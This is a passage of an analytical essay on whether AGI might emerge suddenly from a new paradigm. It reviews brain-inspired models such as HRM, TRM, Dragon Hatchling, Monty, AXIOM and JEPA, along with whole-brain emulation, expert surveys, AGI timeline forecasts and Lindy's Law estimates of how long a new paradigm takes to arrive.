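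CompressARC, a method with no claimed link to the brain, achieves much of the same performance by similar means. It fits a small network to one puzzle at a time, without any earlier training, and solves about 20% to 34% of the first version of ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize.

### Simpler models that did better

HRM's successors gradually moved away from its biological inspiration. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the process. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM already worked this way, with its slow state as the draft and its fast state as the notes. On this reading, the two states can be explained without reference to the brain.

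TRM beat HRM on every test with about a quarter of the parameters. It solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, against HRM's 55.0%. Giving it separate fast and slow networks, as in HRM, lowered the score to 82.4%. Doubling the number of layers lowered it to 79.5%, apparently because the larger network memorised its 1,000 training puzzles instead of learning to solve them. The version that did best on Sudoku solved none of 1,000 mazes. A second version solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Steven Byrnes expects one design to learn any job, but TRM is still far from that, even on grid puzzles.

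Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a trained copy of TRM. It solved 40% of the puzzles when it voted across 1,000 altered versions of each one, but 29.25% when it saw each puzzle once. When a puzzle's code number was blank or wrong, it solved none. It reached nearly all of its accuracy after the first round of reasoning, so on these puzzles the repeated rounds seem to have helped mainly during training.

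In September 2026, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues published *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, for which they retrained HRM, TRM and a related model on the same data and gave them the same tests. They also compared shared and separate networks of equal total size. Sharing worked better on mazes and ARC-AGI, separate networks were slightly better on Sudoku and on a simulation called the Game of Life, and there was almost no difference on arithmetic. They concluded that an explicit hierarchy isn't needed. Technical details of training mattered more, such as how many examples the model saw at once and how much each step could change its internal state.

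Looping does matter for some tasks. In the same study, a network without a loop solved 18.3% of the Sudokus, while the best looped model solved 98.4%. But the loop doesn't need two levels. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that a looped transformer with a single state performs about as well as HRM.

The newest result partly restores support for HRM's original idea that working at several speeds can be useful. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) built a model with one network and one state, but let different parts of the state change at different speeds. The fast parts hold the latest result, while the slow parts average over many steps and alone determine the answer. The model solved 81.9% of the Sudokus when every part changed at the same speed and 91.2% when the speeds varied. Engineers had already tried using several speeds in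 recurrent networks by 2014.

| Model | Hard Sudokus | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, June 2025 | 55.0% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM, October 2025 (best version for each test) | 87.4% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues, September 2026 | 98.4% | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| Glass and colleagues, November 2026 | 91.2% | 50.0% | 8.3% |

These models followed the usual pattern of a prototype stage. A weak first version appeared, other people found its flaws, and scores rose in steps as they fixed them. The models are still far from competitive as general problem-solvers. By 2025, a system built around the LLM Grok 4 had already reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and Grok 4 could also write programs and hold a conversation.

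### From puzzles to language

Like a chess program, a system that only solves grid puzzles can be tiny, so Sapient's next model, which answers questions in ordinary language, is a better test of the fast route. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained this two-speed model, which has a billion parameters, in 46 hours on 16 chips for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, and 56.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which is three times as large and learned from about 150 times as much text, scored 58.0% and 48.0%. Six open models used between 96 and 432 times as much computation as HRM-Text.

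If the two-speed design had caused a saving of that size, it would look very much like the advance Byrnes expects. But the same paper breaks the gain down into steps, all with equal computation, and most of it came from elsewhere:

| Each row adds one change to the row above | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that learns to predict all of the text | 40.6% | 35.4% |
| Learns to predict only the answers, not the questions | 47.7% | 47.0% |
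| Can look at the whole question at once | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Two-speed design in place of the transformer | 60.7% | 56.2% |

The brain-inspired design accounts for a little under 40% of the improvement on both tests. Wang and colleagues also trained other designs, including larger transformers, with about the same computation. The best of these scored 56.7% on MMLU, which narrows the brain-inspired design's lead to four points.

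The training material explains some of the rest. HRM-Text learned from questions paired with answers, whereas ordinary LLMs begin with raw text from the internet. Part of that material was synthetic, so other models had already put some human knowledge into a form convenient for training. The $1,500 doesn't include the cost of those models.

Still, a gain of four to eight points at equal computation is worthwhile, and the two separate networks seem to help with language. A version with a single shared network, like TRM's, was unstable at a billion parameters. At 0.6 billion, it performed about as well as the two-network version but needed twice the computation. The puzzle results therefore don't settle how useful the hierarchy is for other tasks. Wang and colleagues haven't tried the design above a billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

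### Dragon Hatchling

Pathway, an AI start-up, borrowed a different feature of the brain, the way connections between neurons grow stronger or weaker with use. The connections in an LLM stay fixed once training ends, but Pathway's Dragon Hatchling, published in September 2025, adjusts some of its connections as it reads, which gives it a kind of short-term memory. Pathway presented it as a possible "missing link" between today's AI and models of the brain, according to Live Science's *New 'Dragon Hatchling' AI architecture modeled after the human brain*. In tests of language and translation, it performed about as well as GPT-2, a six-year-old model.

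*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more impressive version that reads the examples in an ARC-AGI puzzle one after another and updates its memory after each. It then works on the question in a loop, without putting its reasoning into words, and writes out the answer. Its trained parameters don't change during this process, so unlike HRM and TRM, it can attempt a puzzle that played no part in its training.

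Pathway's model solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a cost of $0.0007 each. HRM cost $1.48 a puzzle because it had to train on the test's examples first. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, an LLM, solved 34.2% on its lowest setting at about 57 times the cost of Pathway's model, or about 11 times after a price cut in July 2026.

It is impossible to tell how much the brain-inspired parts contributed, because Pathway keeps the exact design secret and hasn't reported how the system performs without them. Two outside groups confirmed the score without access to the model's internals, but their members are also co-authors of the paper. Engdahl and colleagues call the design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative".

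They also tested how far the model could extend a rule. After seeing examples of two to four bars sorted by height, it nearly always sorted five correctly. It sorted six bars correctly in 29 of 36 puzzles, seven bars in 8 of 24, and eight bars in only 1 of 24. Most people who can sort four bars can sort eight. When one of the examples already had eight bars, the model solved about half of the eight-bar puzzles, so it has some ability to sort eight bars but doesn't reliably extend the rule to eight from shorter examples.

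### Learning by moving and by playing

The design of the Thousand Brains Project is based on a theory by Jeff Hawkins. He thinks each of the cortex's repeating columns learns complete models of objects, much as a person can learn the shape of a cup by moving a fingertip over it. In his theory, each column stores touch or visual input with its location on the object, and the columns then vote on what the object is.

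The project's software, Monty, works in the same way. A small sensor moves over a simulated object, and Monty records each feature and its position. It compares these features and positions with those of objects it has learned, and rules out the objects that don't fit. Then it moves the sensor to wherever the remaining candidates differ most. When there are several sensors, the modules exchange their lists of possible matches.

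In a 2025 paper, the project's researchers tested Monty on 77 household objects, such as mugs and tools. Monty had to recognise each object and work out which way it was turned. It learned new objects without forgetting earlier ones, which is difficult for ordinary neural networks, and took far less computation to train than an image-recognising transformer. Voting, the feature taken from the brain, also made recognition faster. But the task suits the design very well, since Monty has a built-in coordinate system for solid objects. It can't process sentences or equations, and nobody has shown that the same columns could learn to.

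AXIOM, from the company VERSES, draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains act to reduce their uncertainty about the world. When AXIOM plays a video game, it first divides the picture into objects. It learns a simple rule for how each object moves and another for what happens when two objects meet. It then predicts the results of possible moves and favours those likely to bring either points or useful information. If something happens that its rules don't cover, it adds a new rule, and it later merges similar rules.

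In 2025, VERSES compared AXIOM with two strong game-playing systems based on neural networks, using ten simple games and only 10,000 steps of play in each. AXIOM matched or beat both systems in every game, with a much smaller model. This is a real gain in sample efficiency, which measures how much experience a learner needs. However, VERSES designed the games and built them from plain coloured shapes. AXIOM assumes that the world consists of separate objects, which gave it a large advantage in these games, while the neural networks had to learn to identify objects. AXIOM would have to do as well in cluttered scenes, where objects are hard to tell apart, before the result could count as evidence of a better way of learning.

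### World models, and the money behind them

Yann LeCun's approach is based more on a view of how people think than on the anatomy of the brain. A person who sees a glass slide towards the edge of a table expects it to fall, without picturing every splinter. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), similarly summarises a scene, leaving out details that don't matter, and predicts how the summary will change. A robot plans by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the action that should bring it closest to its goal.

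Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The model first watched more than a million hours of video and then learned from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. As Transformer notes, a robot using it could move unfamiliar objects on command. Meta reported that the robot picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of attempts, compared with 15% for an earlier robot model. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to choose each movement, while a rival that predicts full images took around four minutes. This supports the idea of leaving out detail, though the two models also differ in other ways. A million hours is more than a century of video, so the system isn't learning from as little as a child does.

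LLMs may form some world models without being specially designed to. In a 2022 experiment that Transformer describes, a small GPT-style model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and researchers found a representation of the board inside it. But a later model that gave almost perfect driving directions for New York had an internal map full of impossible streets.

Investors have put large sums into these alternatives, but a company can raise money long before it has anything to show:

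| Company | What it is betting on | Money raised | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | Over $1 billion | No plans for revenue; the evidence so far comes from LeCun's time at Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Learning by trial and error, without human data | Over $1 billion | No product; the evidence so far is AlphaZero, from DeepMind |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World models | $1 billion in 2026 | Interactive scenes that look right but lack real physics |
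| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | LLMs combined with explicit concepts and rules | $13.5 million | A design for a strong, light and flexible sheet |

Unreasonable Labs has the system most explicitly modelled on human thought. Cao believes that people think with a web of concepts that they keep revising, and that an LLM with fixed connections can't produce truly new ideas by itself. The company's proof of concept is a 3D-printed sheet with overlapping scales, like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing such designs for decades, so the example can't show that the system's extra components were necessary.

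None of the four companies has published a result suggesting that its method improves faster than LLMs do.

### Copying a brain outright

The most literal way to build a brain-like machine is whole-brain emulation. Researchers cut a brain into thin slices, photograph them under an electron microscope, trace every neuron and connection, and run the resulting network as software. They don't need to understand how the brain thinks, provided the copy includes everything that matters.

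They have been working up from small animals:

| Brain | Neurons | Step up from the row above | How far the mapping has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | | Complete map in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | 460 times | Complete map in 2024 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 times | One cubic millimetre in 2025, roughly a 500th of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1,200 times | Small samples |

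OpenWorm, a volunteer project, set out in 2011 to simulate the worm, but more than a decade later it still had no program that behaved like a living one. One difficulty is that the worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other. In 2023, researchers at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to.

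Models of the fly brain have worked better. In 2024, a team used the fly's wiring map to build a model of the whole brain from very simple, nearly identical artificial neurons. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons a real fly uses to start feeding. Another group built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown connection strengths on a motion-detection task, much as one trains any neural network. The model's neurons then behaved like the real ones in many respects. But these models reproduce particular circuits, and neither could produce the full range of a fly's behaviour.

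In late 2025, American and Japanese researchers simulated nearly 10 million neurons of the mouse cortex on a supercomputer. They built the model from average figures for each type of cell, because nobody has a full map of any single mouse's brain. The simulation showed that computers can run a model of that size, but it did not produce any mouse-like behaviour.

For people who want to emulate a human brain, these animals are a prototype stage. Each one tests the same procedure on a larger brain, and researchers have already learned from failed attempts to simulate the worm what else they need to measure. Unusually for prototypes, the early versions have almost no commercial value, although a fly's ability to steer through clutter might interest makers of small drones. Robin Hanson's point that an almost-complete copy of a person may be of little use applies to the last step, from a damaged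 human copy to a working one, and not to the decades of animal work before it.

Emulating a series of animal brains could still end in another kind of jump. Researchers could pause a working copy of a mouse's cortex, change one part and see what happened, which they can't easily do in a living animal. If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm, they might find that algorithm in the mouse copy and then reach general intelligence quickly, without copying a human brain.

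### How to tell a prototype from a dead end

The weak results above don't show whether these methods will succeed suddenly, improve gradually or fail. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, gradualists expect first versions to be weak, and a dead end would look much the same.

How quickly they improve with more computation is more informative. Suppose an established method's error falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in computation. Two new methods both start out with half as much error again. One improves at the established rate, while the other's error falls by 20% each time:

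| Computation | Established method | New method, same rate | New method, faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 times more | 81 | 122 | 96 |
| 10,000 times more | 66 | 98 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 times more | 53 | 80 | 39 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate what to look for. At the starting level of computation, nobody could tell the new methods apart. With 100 times as much, both still perform worse than the established method, but one is plainly catching up and would overtake it at about 2,800 times the starting level. A company with a large data centre could reach that level in a single training run, which would surprise people who had only compared scores.

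The experiment wouldn't be expensive. HRM-Text cost about $1,500 to train. At the same price per operation, four runs ranging from a hundredth of its training compute to ten times as much would cost roughly $17,000, and a matching set of transformers would cost the same again. The researchers would also have to give both designs the same data and tune them equally well, which would add to the cost.

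The evidence so far doesn't show that these systems improve faster than LLMs as they grow. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM got worse as it grew, although this may only mean that it had too few puzzles to learn from. HRM-Text did better than ordinary transformers, but the models compared were too close in size to establish a trend. Engdahl and colleagues report that Pathway's design follows "Transformer-like scaling laws" from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters. Pathway presents this as good news because it means the design can grow, but a method that improves at about the same rate as LLMs would follow the existing trend, not exceed it. Monty and AXIOM do such different work from LLMs that plotting them on the same curve would mean little.

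A second useful measurement is sample efficiency on unfamiliar work. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer, plus billions in simulation. The ratio of real miles is over 130,000 to one. It exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because a teenage learner has already spent 16 years seeing and moving, and the car has to meet a higher safety standard.

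A fair test would control for that earlier experience. Researchers could give a new system and an LLM the same background material, then teach both a series of unrelated tasks and count the examples each one needs. HRM's result does not meet this standard, because Sapient turned each puzzle into as many as 1,000 variants and trained on the test's own examples. AXIOM comes closer, but only in a world made to fit its assumptions. If a small system learned many kinds of task, even clumsily, from about as much practice as a person needs, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's idea of a general learning algorithm that LLMs lack.

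Either measurement could reveal a promising method early, but neither can rule out the most extreme version of the fast route, in which the method does nothing useful until its last piece is in place. The curve would then stay flat until the breakthrough, as it would for a dead end. HRM and its relatives borrow one or two features of the brain and learn by the same basic procedure as other neural networks, so Byrnes can reasonably say that they don't contain the algorithm he has in mind. Early evidence for such an algorithm would have to come from neuroscience, in the form of a theory of the cortex that correctly predicted how cortical neurons behave as an animal learns.

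## Expert surveys and forecasts

Many AI researchers doubt that existing methods will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun's doubts about scaling LLMs.

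### Are existing methods enough?

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 participants. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the questions on AGI were also optional, the 76% may come from a self-selected part of the sample.

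The wording of the survey question is a bigger problem, because people who expect different routes could both answer "unlikely". Someone who thinks LLMs need only a better memory and a few new training methods expects the incremental route, while Steven Byrnes expects the fast one because he thinks AGI needs a different kind of algorithm. The survey therefore can't show how many researchers expect a jump.

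Other answers suggest some sympathy for methods modelled on human thought. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and concepts. But working symbolic AI systems have existed since the 1950s, and researchers already combine symbolic AI with LLMs, so these answers don't imply that respondents expect a sudden jump either.

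Experts have favoured brain-modelled methods before. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013, just after AlexNet's success. They asked which approaches might contribute most to AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 170 respondents could pick as many as they liked:

| Approach | Share who picked it |
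|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| A method nobody yet knows | 33% |

The top three approaches all draw on the study of minds or brains, while LLMs came from the next three. Only about 14 more people chose cognitive science than neural networks, but the survey still gives little reason to trust experts' judgment about which paradigm will succeed. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and how soon they expected success.

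They also published survey results from a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, where the organisers asked when scientists would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of 89 people, 25 said within 25 years, or that scientists already knew enough. Another 45 said a century or more, or never. A method that depends on a theory of the cortex can't be completed until that theory exists, and specialists' estimates of how long that would take differed by a century.

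### Questions about suddenness

Müller and Bostrom asked about the speed of progress only after AI reaches roughly human level. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of that point, and 75% within thirty years. The most-cited AI researchers in the sample gave 5% and 50%, while people who had attended a conference on AGI gave 15% and 90%. Because both questions start from human-level AI, someone could answer 100% to each and still expect decades of useful prototypes beforehand.

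Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) came closest to asking directly about emergence, in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether there was a clear, continuous path to AI that automates AI research. Most of those at leading AI companies thought there was, and expected to get there through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome, and one company researcher spoke of a "quantum leap". Even so, 17 of the 25 described a similar progression, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects.

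The company researchers have seen more of the newest systems, which is a reason to give their views more weight. One said that people inside the labs remember which objections turned out to be false. But believers in AGI are more likely to join these companies, which have investors to impress. Academics have the opposite incentive, because colleagues may regard anyone who talks about runaway AI as a crackpot. The sample is small and far from random, as only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

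The interviews also show why a survey about "sudden" AGI would need careful wording. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies keep such systems to themselves, AGI may look sudden to outsiders even though insiders saw a series of prototypes. A better survey would ask how much useful work the best earlier system of the same kind could do at a set time before AGI, for example two years, and would ask separately who had access to that system.

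Some individual researchers have given direct estimates, but few of these concern a jump before AI automates its own research. One is Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, mentioned earlier, of a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress.

### When experts expect AGI

In most large surveys, respondents instead estimate when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, brings together many of the results. The table also includes a poll of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. The definitions of AGI differ from row to row.

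| Who answered | When | Even chance of AGI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 researchers and conference participants | 2012–13 | 2040 | about 27 |
| 738 authors of papers at AI conferences | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2,778 authors of papers at AI conferences and in a journal | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | early 2026 | about 2033 | 7 |
| 59 people working on existential risk | February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |

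Forecasters have often placed AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. The forecasts in the two most recent rows differ from that pattern, but the groups aren't comparable. Metaculus has to use a test that people can check, which tends to set a lower bar. People attend meetings on existential risk partly because they think AGI is close.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the choice of respondents. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Surveys this sensitive to wording can't settle a question as fine as whether AGI will have a short prototype stage or none.

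Individual forecasters are answering many different questions. The table below repeats two forecasts given earlier, from Byrnes in *Foom & Doom 1* and from Demis Hassabis. According to Transformer, Hassabis also thinks that existing techniques might be enough "with some innovation". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil gave his estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month. Sarma and colleagues quote LeCun and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.

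| Person | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI will perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years |
| Hassabis | 2026 | About a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing |
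| Patel | November 2026 | AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation most likely around 2040 |

None of these figures is the probability that AGI will skip the prototype stage. LeCun and Byrnes both reject LLMs as the way to AGI, but LeCun expects gradual work on world models and Byrnes expects a jump. Patel and Erdil disagree mainly about when AI will do the work of experts, and a very fast rise through a series of improving LLMs would be consistent with either forecast.

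### Estimating the wait for a new paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how long the wait for AGI would be if it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again.

The reasoning starts from the assumption that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a paradigm's life. There is then a 25% chance that the paradigm is in the last quarter of its life. The transformer is nine years old. If those nine years are at least three quarters of its life, its whole life is at most twelve years, and its successor will arrive within three. In general, for a paradigm that has lasted T years:

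chance of a successor within t years = t ÷ (T + t)

Alexander does the same for deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and gets a 25% chance of an equally large advance within about five years. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take the next few years seriously.

Another simple model assumes that new paradigms arrive at random, at a constant average rate. If the average is one every nine years, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/9). The two models nearly agree about the near future but differ greatly later on:

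| Chance that a successor has arrived | Lindy's Law, T = 9 | Constant rate, one per 9 years | Lindy's Law, T = 16 | Constant rate, one per 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 6.2 years | 16 years | 11.1 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 12.5 years | 48 years | 22.2 years |

Lindy's Law gives a longer wait because it allows that paradigms may usually last much longer than nine years. A constant rate of one per nine years assumes that the average is known to be nine years, but an average can't be established from one unfinished case.

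The starting date also matters a lot. If one counts reasoning models as a new paradigm, as OpenAI does, and measures from 2024, T is two years, and Lindy's Law gives a 25% chance of the next paradigm within eight months. AGI may also need more than one advance. If it needs two as large as the transformer, one after the other, and such advances arrive at a constant rate of one per nine years, it takes almost nine years to reach a 25% chance of having both, compared with 2.6 years for one.

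Neither model accounts for how much effort goes into the search. Alexander expects growing numbers of researchers to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and thinks AI will speed up the search further. He therefore treats the Lindy's Law estimate as an upper bound on the wait. But he also predicts that companies will ignore new paradigms while scaling LLMs still works, which could make the wait longer than that bound.

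The successor may already exist, since even the transformer looked like a modest advance in 2017. In an interview with Field and colleagues, a PhD student argued that people often can't tell in advance which ideas will shift a paradigm. The models estimate when somebody will invent the successor, but people may not recognize it until years later, and AGI may take longer still.

### From obscure papers to AGI in seven years

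In October 2025, Byrnes argued with a sceptic on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, about how quickly a new paradigm could lead to AGI. The sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, and thought that even if somebody discovered a new paradigm soon, it was "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to working AGI in that time.

Byrnes replied with the history of LLMs. In 2018 they were the subject of a paper or two, and the best AI couldn't pass a school science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Seven years later there were some 40,000 papers about them, and they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Predicting this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. Byrnes suggested starting from about even odds that seven years is enough, because some things in AI take less time and others take more. He also thinks a new paradigm could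 now move faster because there is more computing power and better software.

The sceptic answered that LLMs aren't AGI, so they show only that a lot can happen in seven years. Much of the software is also specific to deep learning and might not suit a different method. Other intervals are longer. About 41 years passed between the invention of backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, and AlexNet's success. LeCun published his plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said in 2024 that it would take at least another decade, for a total of at least twelve years from the paper to AGI.

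Byrnes objected that 2022, when LeCun's paper came out, was the wrong starting point for measuring how much warning people will get, because hardly anyone prepared for AGI then. If LeCun's method works, most people will notice only when it does something that LLMs can't, and Byrnes guesses that superintelligence would then be zero to two years away.

Byrnes and the sceptic were partly estimating different periods. A method could spend ten years in obscure papers and another year or two going from its first impressive results to superintelligence, in which case both would be partly right. On the seven-year question, Byrnes has the better argument. The sceptic eventually said that "extremely unlikely" was an intuition from watching AI progress, which is a weak basis for near-certainty. The sceptic had also argued that LLMs hadn't yet made a novel scientific discovery, but that stopped being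 true within a year. Byrnes's even odds have little evidence behind them either, because no paradigm has yet reached AGI to show how long it takes.

Alexander's conclusion depends heavily on how long a new architecture would take to develop into AGI. If a successor to the transformer has a 25% chance of appearing by 2029 and then needs seven years of development, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2036. Alexander expects a much shorter delay because the data centres needed for scaling up now exist.

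### How forecasters have done

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a top score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September.

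In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, experts estimated how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at only 30%. OpenAI's solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, arrived in September 2026. Spread evenly over the 15 years, the experts' estimates imply a chance of about 2% in the first year for the doubters and about 5% for the optimists. The experts may have had a different spread in mind, but even the optimists probably did not expect a solution so soon.

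Nearly all of these misses happened because AI improved faster than expected, so they aren't independent. They are a good reason to shorten forecasts for existing methods, but they are much weaker evidence about Byrnes's prediction, because none of the questions concerned a method that didn't yet exist. Company leaders did best at forecasting the progress of their own products, but that doesn't mean they would also be best at spotting a rival paradigm.

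Experts' poor forecasting record makes it harder to dismiss a jump because most of them don't expect one. But it doesn't make a jump much more likely, since they might also be too optimistic about new methods. Genewein and colleagues call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous", because nobody knows how much data, energy and computation the new method would need.

Experts are more useful on questions close to their own work, such as whether their companies are already testing alternatives to LLMs. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. This hire is better evidence than an anonymous survey answer that a leading company sees value in looking beyond the transformer, but it doesn't show that OpenAI expects a replacement to arrive suddenly.

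Forecasters could also make the dispute easier to test by predicting intermediate results. They might estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a system that learns without imitating human data will beat the best LLM at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and how well its predecessor will have done on the same tasks a year earlier. Gradualists should expect the predecessor to have done respectably, while Byrnes should expect it to have done poorly.
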